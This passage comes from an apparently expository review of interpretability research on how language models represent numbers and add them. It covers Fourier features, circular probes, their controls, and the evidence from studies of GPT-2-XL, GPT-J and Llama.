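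The helix's circle of period 100 is harder to defend. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it to the numbers from 0 to 99, over which it makes exactly one turn, much as a phantom would. Their test on numbers left out of the fit doesn't rule out a phantom, because any smooth curve would place those numbers about correctly. Fitting a wider range of numbers would be a better test, because a phantom's period would grow with the range while a true period would stay at 100.

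This test doesn't work for weekdays and months, because one turn per week or year is both the slowest possible wave and the circle a model would need for calendar arithmetic. A circle that comes from word statistics could still be useful, since a later layer could learn to read it.

### A spike without readable remainders

Fu and colleagues proved that a Fourier spike at a short period is not enough for a linear probe to recover a number's remainder.

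The numbers from 0 to N−1 fall into T groups by their remainder after division by T, where T divides N. Let Φ_T be the total Fourier power at the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T−1)/T. Fu and colleagues show that Φ_T/N equals the variance of the group averages. The power therefore measures how far apart the averages are, but not how widely each group's members scatter around their own average.

The first part of their theorem is that some power is necessary. If Φ_T is zero, all the groups have the same average, so no linear boundary can separate them completely. The theorem's stronger claim, that no linear probe can beat chance, isn't quite right for lopsided groups. If three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2 and three odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero, but a cut at zero classifies four of the six correctly.

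The second part is that no amount of power is sufficient. The proof uses a one-dimensional embedding. For T = 2, each number is n = r + 2m, where r is 0 if n is even and 1 if n is odd, and its embedding is A·r + B·m. The table compares two values of B with A = 1.

| n | r | m | Embedding with B = 0.1 | Embedding with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
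| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 3 |

When B is 0.1, any cut between 0.2 and 1 separates odd from even. When B equals A, the numbers 1 and 2 have the same embedding, and so do 3 and 4, so no probe can tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4. The power at period 2 depends on the total for the odd numbers minus the total for the even ones, which is 3 in both columns. With 1,000 numbers and B = A, the best cut classifies only 50.1% of them correctly, yet the power at period 2 is still about four times the power at neighbouring frequencies.

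Real embeddings have many dimensions, so a probe can search for a direction that separates the groups. The probe fails if the group averages differ mainly along directions in which members of the same group differ even more.

Fu and colleagues found this failure in practice. They trained several networks of up to about 320 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of web text, with the same tokenizer, including a transformer, a Gated DeltaNet (a newer design that reads text by updating a running memory) and an LSTM (an older design of that kind). They also tested the raw frequency of each number in the training text. These three networks and the raw frequencies all had clear Fourier spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10.

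The probes had to predict remainders for numbers outside their training data. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, (accuracy − 1/T)/(1 − 1/T), as a percentage. A kappa of 85 at T = 10 corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

| Source of the number representations | T = 2 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95 | 78 |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85 | 39 |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
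| Raw frequency in text | chance | chance |

The ordinary LSTM had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer, but its ratio of between-group to within-group variation, measured along its best direction, was about a hundred times smaller than the transformer's. The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw frequencies, which suggests its embeddings record little about a number beyond how common it is. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to its input rather than replace it, made much of the missing information readable. The raw frequencies are a less fair comparison because they give the probe only one value per number.

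Fu et al. criticize work that infers modular structure from Fourier spectra, including work by Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. The criticism is fair when the only evidence is a plot of embeddings. It is weaker against the explanation of the modulo-113 network, which is also supported by the neurons' output and by ablations.

Agreement between models on the strongest frequencies for numbers also needs to be compared with a baseline. In an appendix, Štefánik and colleagues report that randomly chosen word pieces also have a handful of stronger frequencies, although their power is spread much more evenly than it is for numbers. When the comparison included more than about 250 frequencies, agreement between models was higher for the random pieces than for the numbers.

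Two models' Fourier spectra should agree somewhat on any fixed list of tokens. The total power at each frequency depends only on the dot products between embeddings, so models that agree on which tokens are similar will have similar spectra, whatever the tokens mean. For numbers, the concentration of power in a few frequencies is stronger evidence than the agreement between models.

### Six parameters for seven weekdays

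A circular probe predicts two coordinates, the cosine and sine of an item's angle on a circle. Suppose it predicts each coordinate with a weighted sum of five principal components plus a constant. It then has six adjustable parameters per coordinate to fit only seven days of the week. With a sixth component, it could fit the seven days perfectly in any order, unless their representations happened to span fewer than six dimensions.

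Even with only five components, the probe can fit a circle well to random vectors if there are few of them. If the seven weekday vectors were random, the probe would on average explain 5/6, or 83%, of the variation in the circle's coordinates. It would explain 5/11, or 45%, for the twelve months, and about 0.5% for 1,000 numbers. A good fit to weekdays is therefore weak evidence of a circle, while a similar fit to hundreds of numbers would be strong evidence.

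Engels and colleagues used a probe close to this example on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They took the model's activations at the weekday in prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and reduced them to five principal components. Their probe has no constant term, so it has five parameters per coordinate. They had 49 prompts, one for each pairing of a weekday with a number of days from one to seven, but only seven target points. If the activation for Monday changes little with the number of days, the seven Monday prompts provide little more evidence than one.

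Engels and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions to limit overfitting. They used the probe to change the weekday in the model's activations and measured the effect on the model's answer, rather than relying on the quality of the fit.

Researchers can also test a probe on days left out of its training. Štefánik and colleagues trained theirs on six weekdays and tested whether it could identify the seventh, repeating this for each day. It got six of the seven right in every model they tested, and 11 of the 12 months. An earlier probe design got between three and seven weekdays right. All the new probe's errors were on the first item in the list, Monday or January, and when the researchers reversed the list, the errors moved to Sunday and December. They suspect the probe's formula has a blind spot at zero, which would make the errors a fault of the probe rather than a gap in the models'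 representations.

A circular probe can clearly fail when it is fitted to enough items. Fu and colleagues trained two transformers from scratch on different addition tasks, then fitted a circular probe to each network's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 to predict the last digit. On test numbers, the probe was right 84% of the time for one network and 11% for the other, compared with 10% for guessing.

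### Which controls rule out what?

Shuffling the items tests whether a probe would fit any order equally well. Seven weekdays have only 360 circular orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so a researcher can try them all and check whether the true order fits best. Kantamneni and Tegmark's shuffled helix is a similar control. But shuffling doesn't rule out phantom oscillations, because they also depend on the true order.

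Testing a probe on held-out values shows whether it has merely memorised its training items. It doesn't rule out phantom patterns, since an unseen Wednesday will fall between Tuesday and Thursday on any smooth loop. To test for phantoms, researchers can check whether the strongest waves are simply the slowest ones, and whether their periods lengthen as the range of items grows.

A Fourier spike can come from how often each number appears in the text rather than from anything the model has learned about remainders. Frequency baselines help check for this. The simplest is the spectrum of the raw counts. A stronger one is a network trained on altered text that keeps the counts but destroys the contexts in which numbers appear. If this network has the same spikes as the original model, the spikes are not evidence that the original model has learned more than the counts. A probe for remainders,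 tested on held-out numbers, can then show whether it has.

None of these controls shows that a model uses what it stores. GPT-2 has circles for both weekdays and months, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly. Random guessing would average 7 and 12 correct answers, respectively.

Causal intervention directly tests whether a model uses the circle. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, Engels and colleagues set a weekday's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A flexible probe can find a plane that separates the weekdays in almost any order, so it would be useful to compare this result with the same intervention on a circle with the days in scrambled order.

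The intervention also has to test the calculation in question, because a model can have a real circle and not use it to calculate. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has a circle for the months but doesn't use it to work out which month is six months after August.

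## Where do the periods 2, 5 and 10 come from, and do they help a model to add?

Toy networks trained on addition modulo 113 learn different frequencies in each training run, while almost all pretrained language models represent numbers with periods 2, 5 and 10. The difference comes from the data. With a prime modulus, no frequency has an advantage over another, but people write numbers in base 10, and this affects which numbers they use, which words appear around those numbers and how tokenizers split them.

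### Why a prime modulus has no preferred frequency

Suppose we relabel every number n as 2n modulo 113. No two numbers get the same label, and every correct sum stays correct, because 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). But a wave that completes one cycle over the new labels completes two over the old ones. The same relabeling works with any multiplier from 1 to 112. The task therefore favors no frequency over another, and only the random starting weights can determine which ones a model learns.

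He and colleagues worked out how this happens in their networks without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies, and training amplifies them at different rates. A frequency grows fastest if it starts large and its initial output offset is close to twice its input offset, the relationship found in the trained network. They prove that the leading frequency grows exponentially faster than the others, until the neuron responds to that frequency alone. Different neurons end up with different frequencies. With modulus 23 and 512 neurons, the network used all 11 available frequencies.

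With a prime modulus, the network also can't get the answer's exact remainder on division by a smaller number from the inputs' remainders alone. In ordinary addition, the sum of two even numbers is always even. Modulo 113, however, 112 + 2 is 1, so knowing that both inputs are even isn't enough to tell whether the answer is even. The network has to rely on the fuzzy sets of candidates that McCracken and colleagues describe, which a few random frequencies can supply.

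### Which properties of text produce the features?

Fu and colleagues retrained their roughly 300-million-parameter transformer after changing either the numbers in its training text or how much of the text it could process at once. They then checked again for spikes and readable remainders.

The most drastic change replaced every number token with a random draw from all the number tokens in the training text. This kept how often each number occurred but destroyed any connection between a number and the text around it. The spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 hardly changed, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. The counts alone are therefore enough to produce the spikes, presumably because people use round numbers so often.

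In a milder change, they kept the words in place but replaced the numbers with a run of consecutive number tokens from elsewhere in the training text. These numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer fitted the words around them. The probe's kappa for the last digit fell from 85.4 to 28.8, and the lower figure corresponds to an accuracy of about 36%.

The other experiments left the text unchanged and restricted the context the model could use. Some cut the context from 1,024 tokens to a short window. Others divided each passage into segments, limited how many number tokens each segment could contain, and prevented the model from using context from other segments.

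| Training condition | Kappa for the last digit (T = 10) |
|---|---|
| Original text, full context | 85.4 |
| At most 8 number tokens per segment | 77.2 |
| At most 2 number tokens per segment | 53.0 |
| 1 number token per segment | 45.0 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Context of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
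| Numbers resampled at random | chance |

The model with one number token per segment never saw two numbers together, so it can't have learned about last digits from sums. It still reached 45.0 for the last digit and 85.9 for odd versus even, so the surrounding words must carry much of the information. For example, a price is more likely than a rough estimate to end in 9. The gap between 45.0 and 85.4 is harder to interpret. Fu and colleagues attribute it to interactions between numbers, but dividing the passage into segments also leaves the model with fewer words around each number.

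The score also depends on the training method. The unaltered transformer scored 85.4 with Muon, a newer optimizer, and 72.1 with the common optimizer AdamW. Word2vec and PPMI, two older methods that learn only from which words occur near each other, scored 29.3 and 27.1 on the same text.

Probes on the unaltered model scored 96.1 for remainders modulo 2, 63.5 for modulo 5 and 34.9 for modulo 4, and stayed near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The embeddings of some larger models do contain remainders modulo 3, and those of DeepSeek-V3 even contain remainders modulo 7, so base 10 seems to determine which remainders are easiest to learn without preventing a model from learning the others.

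During pretraining on text, both the Fourier power of the features and the probe accuracy rose smoothly from the start, without the delayed jump seen in the modulo-113 network. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because numbers keep appearing in new contexts and the model has no fixed set of examples to memorise.

### How surrounding words can make a circle

Karkada and colleagues, who derived the circle of months from word statistics, call the regularity behind it translation symmetry, because only the time between two months matters. To explain the symmetry, they suppose that each word i has its own time of year, tᵢ, and that its probability at time t is P(i)·(1 + g(t − tᵢ)), where g is a bump that is highest at zero. "Ski" would have its bump in winter and "beach" in summer. If the time of year is the only thing that links the words, averaging over the year gives

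P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) [1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)].

Here P(i, j) is the probability that words i and j occur together, and K depends only on the gap between their times of year, as the symmetry requires.

The theory predicts that months should form a circle even if they never occur together, because every seasonal word provides evidence about the time of year. Karkada and colleagues tested this by deleting all co-occurrences between months from the statistics for 25,000 words in English Wikipedia, then computing 1,000-dimensional embeddings. The months, excluding the ambiguous word "May", still formed a circle in the right order. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover that order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The deletion changes only 144 entries in the co-occurrence table, too few to disturb a pattern that many other words share.

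The result for isolated number tokens is similar, since last digits remained partly readable even though the numbers never appeared together. But translation symmetry alone does not explain periods 2, 5 and 10, because similarity that fades with distance favours long periods. A period of 10 requires numbers 10 apart to occur in more similar contexts than numbers 9 or 11 apart. The theory allows for such a pattern, but Karkada and colleagues' experiments concern time and geography, so they don't show that it accounts for numbers. Their proofs also apply only to fixed word embeddings, so they don't cover how the circle of months in a large language model becomes rounder from layer to layer when the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month.

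### Learning the periods from sums

The training text of language models also contains sums. To test what models learn from addition alone, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from scratch only on problems of the form a + b = c. One group of networks added numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer split into tokens of up to three digits. Another group added numbers with sums up to 999, so every number was a single token.

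All the nine-digit networks developed sharp Fourier peaks, and probes on them predicted remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, with every optimizer and random seed tested. Probes on the three-digit networks stayed near chance in every case. With Muon, the three-digit networks had Fourier peaks at frequencies unrelated to base 10. With AdamW, one three-digit network eventually learned to add unseen pairs and another never did.

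The explanation lies in how a long sum splits into tokens. Consider 456,789 + 123,456 = 580,245. The last token of the answer comes from 789 + 456 = 1,245, of which the model must write 245 and carry 1. The token before it comes from 456 + 123 + 1 = 580. In general, each output token is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + carry) modulo 1000.

Splitting the number therefore turns ordinary addition into a series of modular additions, much like the toy task but with modulus 1000 instead of 113. Since 1000 is 2³ × 5³, reducing a sum modulo 1000 leaves its remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 unchanged. These networks also use the same matrix for their embeddings and output weights, so training them to produce the right answers directly shapes the embeddings.

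When every sum is a single token below 1000, ordinary addition gives the same answers as addition modulo 1000 or modulo 1111, so the training examples don't favour either modulus. The network could still use the fact that two odd numbers have an even sum, but it doesn't need to.

The two tasks differ in other ways, too. There are only about 500,000 single-token problems, and the networks trained on each one roughly 1,000 times. Fu and colleagues therefore also compared two tokenizers on the same task, six-digit addition. The network whose tokenizer split numbers into three-digit pieces learned the periods, while the network that received most numbers as single tokens did not. This is a better comparison, although having a separate token for most six-digit numbers also leaves far fewer training examples of each token.

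### What happens in other bases?

If the periods come from base 10, changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in three bases:

| Base | Factors | Remainders that probes could read |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 × 5 | modulo 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3 × 5 | modulo 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | none |

They explain the pattern with coprime factors, meaning factors that share no divisor greater than 1. Since 2 and 5 are coprime, a digit's remainders modulo 2 and modulo 5 identify it, and a network can add the two remainders separately. For 7 + 8, the remainders modulo 2 are 1 and 0, which add to 1. The remainders modulo 5 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, leaving remainder 0. The only digit that is odd and divisible by 5 is 5, the last digit of 15. Base 15 splits in the same way into 3 and 5.

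Base 16 does not split like this, because a number's remainder modulo 8 already determines its remainders modulo 4 and 2. For example, 3 and 11 have the same remainder modulo 8, so all three remainders together can't distinguish them. Fu and colleagues conclude that the network has too little incentive to learn the remainders for smaller moduli.

The results show that the base affects the periods, but the explanation for base 16 seems incomplete. Two odd numbers have an even sum in any base, and the last digit of a sum in base 16 is still a remainder modulo 16. The lack of coprime factors doesn't explain why the network learned neither pattern. Experiments in base 9 (3 × 3) and base 12 (3 × 4) would test this explanation. If it is right, remainders should be readable in base 12 but not in base 9.

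### Do pretrained embeddings help a model learn to add?

Zhou and colleagues trained a pretrained GPT-2-XL and a randomly initialized copy to answer questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The pretrained model got 99.74% of the test questions right and the randomly initialized one got 94.44%, so pretraining cut the error rate by a factor of about 20. The model trained from scratch had no Fourier spikes in its embeddings or in the outputs of its later layers. Its answers were often off by one, as expected if it estimated the size of the sum without working out the last digit. Every number was a single token, so the missing spikes also fit the three-digit results of Fu and colleagues.

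A second experiment narrowed the source of the advantage to the token embeddings. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95% accuracy when Zhou and colleagues trained it from scratch. When they instead used the pretrained model's token embeddings, kept them frozen, and trained all the other weights from random values, it reached 100% for each of five random seeds and learned much faster.

The embeddings alone therefore account for the improvement. It is less certain that the periodic features account for it, because pretrained embeddings also contain a number's size and the meanings of the words in the question. Researchers could test this by removing only the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the pretrained embeddings and repeating the training.

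In a closer comparison, Fu and colleagues took their model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with resampled numbers, and trained both further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The model trained on ordinary text learned considerably faster. Both models started with Fourier spikes, so the spikes alone can't explain the difference. Readable remainders may explain it, but the model trained with resampled numbers had also never been trained on text that used numbers sensibly, which could have harmed any of its layers.

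### Building the features in

Researchers can also build the features by hand, so they know exactly what the embedding contains. *FoNE* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives each number a single token and encodes it with a sine and a cosine for each digit, using periods 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. For 567, these features encode the remainders 7, 67 and 567. The periods 10 and 100 are necessary because 566 and 567 almost coincide on the circle of period 1,000. To produce an answer, the model outputs two coordinates for each digit, and the method picks the closest of ten points on a circle.

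The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to add six-digit decimals. With FoNE, a network with about 38 million parameters reached 99% accuracy after training on 6,400 examples, while networks with conventional embeddings needed 409,600, or 64 times as many. In the conference version of the paper (ICLR 2026), Zhou and colleagues report that a network of this size also outperformed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication.

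Part of this advantage comes from FoNE putting the whole number in one token, with each digit in a fixed place, so the network doesn't have to assemble it from pieces. One experiment partly separates this effect from that of the circles. When the researchers kept the single token but wrote 567 as the three values 5, 6 and 7, the best accuracy was 99.3% after 100 passes through the data, and FoNE did better after six. They attribute the difference to normalisation, a step that rescales vectors inside the network and makes 888 and 999 look almost the same. Rescaling doesn't change a point's angle, so a circle avoids the problem. An embedding that gave each digit its own unrelated direction would also avoid it, and would be a stronger baseline to compare with the circles.

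FoNE also shows that periods 2 and 5 aren't strictly necessary, since adding them to period 10 made almost no difference to accuracy. Replacing period 10 with period 5 reduced accuracy on decimal addition to 1.52%, which the researchers attribute to the model confusing digits such as 2 and 7. They suggest that language models learn the extra periods to make the representation more robust, but don't test this.

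*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) argues that FoNE fails some of the paper's requirements for a good number embedding, but agrees that FoNE's sines and cosines make addition simple, because adding a number rotates each sine-cosine pair around a circle. FoNE therefore shows that Fourier features can make addition easy to learn, but not that models trained on ordinary text add by rotation.

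### Strengthening the features in existing models

Two studies intervene in models that already have periodic features. One of them, *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025), found that some arithmetic errors occur because a number's embedding departs from the model's usual sinusoidal pattern. Moving such embeddings closer to the pattern improved accuracy. This is fairly direct evidence that the pattern is useful, although one of the models, OLMo 2 32B, didn't follow it.

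Štefánik and colleagues (ACL 2026) instead trained sinusoidal probes to read the correct result of a calculation from a model's activations. For each number from 0 to 999, they then constructed a vector that the probe would read as that number. Whenever a model got a multiplication or division wrong, they mixed the vector for the correct answer into its activations. In the best cases, this corrected 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors.

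Štefánik and colleagues take this as evidence that accurate arithmetic depends on precise sinusoidal representations. But the intervention also gives the model the correct answer, as would any effective way of writing that answer into the activations. The result shows that later layers can use a number written in this form, but not that a weak sinusoidal pattern caused the original errors or that a stronger one would improve the model's arithmetic. A better test would sharpen the pattern without using the correct answer.

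The features can also be present without affecting the answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested recent models, including two versions of GPT-OSS and Gemma 4, on a counting task. Probes could read features of period 10 in every model near the end of the computation. The researchers rotated these features by the angle that corresponds to adding between 1 and 9 to the count. The answer changed in at most 6 of 180 prompts per model, no more often than when they rotated a random pair of directions. It never changed to the number the rotation should have produced. A model may still use such features for addition, or earlier in the computation.

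## How does a language model combine the size of a sum with its remainders?

A rough estimate of a sum and its last digit are enough to give the exact answer. Suppose a model estimates 15 + 93 as about 110 and computes that the last digit is 8. The answer is then 108, because 98 and 118 are further from the estimate. Zhou and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how a pretrained model uses periodic features to add, and found that GPT-2-XL splits addition into these two parts.

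The experiments use a copy of GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on sums of two numbers up to 260. It got 99.74% of its test problems right. The limit of 260 keeps every answer within 520, the largest number the model represents as a single token. The fine-tuning took 50 passes through 27,400 problems, each in one of five wordings.

### From an estimate to an exact answer

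Zhou and colleagues followed the calculation with the logit lens, a method that applies the model's output weights to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. This gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct one, and later layers corrected it.

They then applied the output weights separately to what each attention block and each MLP adds to the residual stream. For 15 + 93, most MLPs gave higher logits to numbers near 108, which they call approximation. Other outputs raised the logits of all numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by some number, which they call classification. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention block in layer 40 raised those of numbers that match 108 modulo 5 and modulo 10. Nearly all the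 attention blocks produced periodic patterns like these.

A Fourier transform of these logits over the candidate answers from 0 to 520 splits them into waves with periods of 520, 260, 173.3 and so on down to 2. Averaged over the test problems and the last 15 layers, the outputs of both attention and MLPs had spikes at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. The MLP outputs also had some strong waves with long periods, but the attention outputs did not.

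The spikes alone prove little, because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its token embeddings and its output weights, and its number embeddings already have spikes at these periods. Multiplying almost any vector by that matrix would therefore give logits with similar spikes. But the output weights can't explain why the waves in the example favour the correct answer, or why the MLPs have long waves that attention lacks.

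### Why the model needs both long and short waves

The waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 can determine only the last digit of the answer. If that digit is 8, they leave 52 candidates between 0 and 520, and the model needs waves with longer periods to choose among them.

A wave with period 520 rises and falls only once over the whole range, so it can favour numbers around 108 over numbers around 400. But it hardly distinguishes 108 from 109, which are 0.69° apart on its circle. To put the peak at 108, the model has to mix the wave's sine and cosine in the right proportions, and an error of one degree moves the peak by about 1.4 numbers. On the circle of period 10, neighbouring numbers are 36° apart, so the peak can be off by almost 18° and still be closest to the right digit.

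The table shows how the waves add up in a simplified case, where five waves of equal strength all peak exactly at 108.

| Period | 108 | 109 | 110 | 118 | 208 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.355 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 5 | 0.309 | 1.809 | 4.993 | 4.355 |

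The short waves give 109 and 110 much lower scores than 108, but 118 scores almost as much as 108. A wave of intermediate length, such as one with a period of 52, would widen that gap by adding 1 to the score of 108 and only 0.355 to that of 118. In the real model the waves differ in strength, and Zhou and colleagues found that the five strongest waves in the final logits for 15 + 93 add up to a peak at 108.

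They also tested single waves by removing all the others from the output of every attention block and MLP. With only the wave of period 2, the model's answer was correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time. With only the wave of period 520, the model gave the exact answer less than 4% of the time, and its answers formed a bell curve around the correct one. A long wave therefore carries information about the sum's size, but not enough to determine the exact sum.

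### Filtering out the long or short waves

To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, Zhou and colleagues built two filters. Each removes the chosen waves from the logits that an output vector would produce, while changing the vector as little as possible. One filter removes the low frequencies, which are the waves longer than the fiftieth (period 10.4). The other removes the high frequencies, which are the fiftieth wave and all shorter ones, including every wave that helps determine the last digit. The table gives the model's accuracy after filtering, compared with 99.74% without it.

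| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| High frequencies | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

Removing low frequencies does serious damage in the MLPs and almost none in attention. Removing high frequencies does much more damage in attention than in the MLPs. The damage in attention is unlikely to come simply from the number of directions removed. The high-frequency filter removes about 420 directions, far more than the other filter, but removing the same directions from the MLPs has little effect.

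Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and attention mainly finds its remainders. The last column of the table shows that these roles overlap considerably. Removing high frequencies from attention lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore contain information about remainders that can partly replace what attention loses. Similarly, attention seems to supply some information about size when the MLPs lack it. In their preprint, Zhou and colleagues named only the MLPs as the main source of the size estimate, but in the published version they add that attention contributes.

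The filters also cannot establish which layer calculates a remainder. They select directions by their effect on the final logits, even in early layers, whose outputs mostly affect the answer through later layers. An attention block that loses its short waves might have calculated a remainder or copied one that an earlier layer calculated.

The model's mistakes after filtering are better evidence for the two roles than the accuracy figures. When Zhou and colleagues removed low frequencies from the MLPs, the model's answers were off by multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right but the size was wrong. When they removed high frequencies from attention, every error was smaller than 6, so the answers were close but often had the wrong last digit. For 15 + 93, which is 108, removing the low frequencies would produce a mistake like 98 or 158, and removing the high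 frequencies would produce one like 106 or 111.

The results don't establish what the long waves represent. The dividing line groups together all waves with periods above 10.4, including one of period 100, which could encode the tens digit. Errors that are multiples of 10 could therefore come from removing either a smooth estimate of size or separate features for the tens and hundreds digits. The bell curve from the wave of period 520 and the rough answers in the middle layers suggest that a smooth estimate is at least part of the method.

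### Evidence from models without fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues also studied GPT-J and Phi-2, which have 6 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, without training them on addition. Neither model could do the task from the question alone, so they put four worked examples in each prompt. The outputs of attention and MLPs in the last 15 layers again had a few strong waves, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They did not run the filter experiments on these models, so the evidence that the models depend on the waves is much weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe these findings as preliminary.

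The other evidence comes from mistakes. The table gives the share of each model's errors that were multiples of 10.

| Model | Worked examples in the prompt | Errors that were multiples of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 4 | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 4 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | none | 100% |
| GPT-4 | none | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | none | 87% |

The last three are closed models, whose activations outside researchers can't inspect. Because the errors are similar, Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that Fourier features probably play a critical role in them too. They don't report how many errors the percentages are based on, and a model that rarely fails at such small sums may have made only a few.

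### Why errors do not identify the mechanism

A model that finds the last digit of a sum reliably and its size less reliably should make errors that are multiples of 10, but a child who adds column by column makes them too. In 47 + 38 = 85, forgetting to carry the 1 gives 75, and misreading the 4 as a 5 gives 95.

Levy and Geva attribute the same pattern in Llama 3 8B to the model representing each digit separately. When the model added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last. GPT-4o made similar errors on sums of 20 numbers.

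Larger models also make mistakes that look like failed column addition. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several models to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Many of the errors were what they call close carries, where the model carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In 10 + 19, a wrongly carried 1 gives 39 instead of 29. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were of this type. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more often shifted one number sideways before adding.

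Even if a model makes errors most often when the sum of the lower digits is just below or just above the point where a carry is due, that doesn't show that it adds column by column. A model that estimated the size of that sum imprecisely would show the same pattern of errors.

To choose between these explanations, researchers need to look inside the model or at which problems it gets wrong. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) looks inside the model, using a probe to check whether the activations still contain the correct sum for a column when the written digit is wrong. In one group of errors, the activations contain the correct sum but the digit is off by exactly 1, which suggests a mistaken carry. The remaining errors are more scattered and seem to have another cause.

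Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J answered with a wrong number, that number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If lost carries caused the low answers, those problems should more often have last digits that add up to 10 or more, but they found no significant sign of this. They also found that the strongest wave in GPT-J's final logits most often had period 10, so numbers 10 above and below the answer also score highly. The logits usually slope downwards as numbers grow, which would explain why low answers are more common.

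This result supports Zhou and colleagues' account for GPT-J and is evidence against lost carries in particular. It doesn't rule out a model that handles each digit separately and sometimes gets the tens digit wrong for another reason.

Experiments on other models provide direct evidence that they handle digits separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for MLP neurons whose activity depends on the digits in one column. They then copied the activations of one such group from one problem into another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, and copying the units group from the second problem into the first changed the first answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, this produced exactly the intended answer for 51% of problems when they changed the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. None of these problems involved a carry.

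With a single estimate of size, the tens digit could not easily change while the hundreds digit stayed the same. Llama 3 8B may therefore divide the work more finely than GPT-2-XL, or the filters may have been too coarse to reveal the same division in GPT-2-XL. Baeumel and colleagues also mention Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the rough size of the result and another for its last digit. That is closer to what Zhou and colleagues found.

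### How close is this to the toy algorithm?

The final step looks much the same as in the modulo-113 network, where a handful of waves also combine to single out one number.

Unlike addition modulo 113, ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so 108 and 8 are different answers even though they match on every short wave. GPT-2-XL therefore needs long waves for the size of the sum and short ones for its last digit. The modulo-113 network doesn't need to represent size, and all its frequencies play the same kind of role.

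The effect of fine-tuning is also unclear. The model had periodic embeddings before fine-tuning, but Zhou and colleagues ran the filter experiments only on the model they had fine-tuned on thousands of sums. That training may have strengthened a method the model already used, or created a new way of using the embeddings. Applying the same filters to GPT-J with worked examples in the prompt would help to distinguish these possibilities.

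The largest gap in the evidence is in the middle of the calculation. The toy network multiplies the sines and cosines of its two inputs, a and b, but Zhou and colleagues do not show that GPT-2-XL does this. They use Fourier transforms to describe how the logits vary across candidate answers, whereas finding the products would require measuring how activations vary with a and b. A model that had memorised the last digit of the sum for each of the 100 pairs of digits could also produce logits that repeat every 10 numbers.

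Attention's role in finding remainders doesn't show that a model uses the Clock, even though attention can multiply. The filters can't distinguish calculating a remainder from copying it, and in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the addition.

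## Do pretrained models add with the Clock algorithm?

GPT-J turns periodic representations of two numbers into a periodic representation of their sum, mostly in its MLPs. Kantamneni and Tegmark take this as evidence that pretrained language models add with the Clock algorithm. Theirs is the strongest claim so far that a large model uses a toy network's method of addition. However, they did not find the operation that combines the two numbers, and that operation distinguishes the Clock from competing algorithms.

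### The proposed steps

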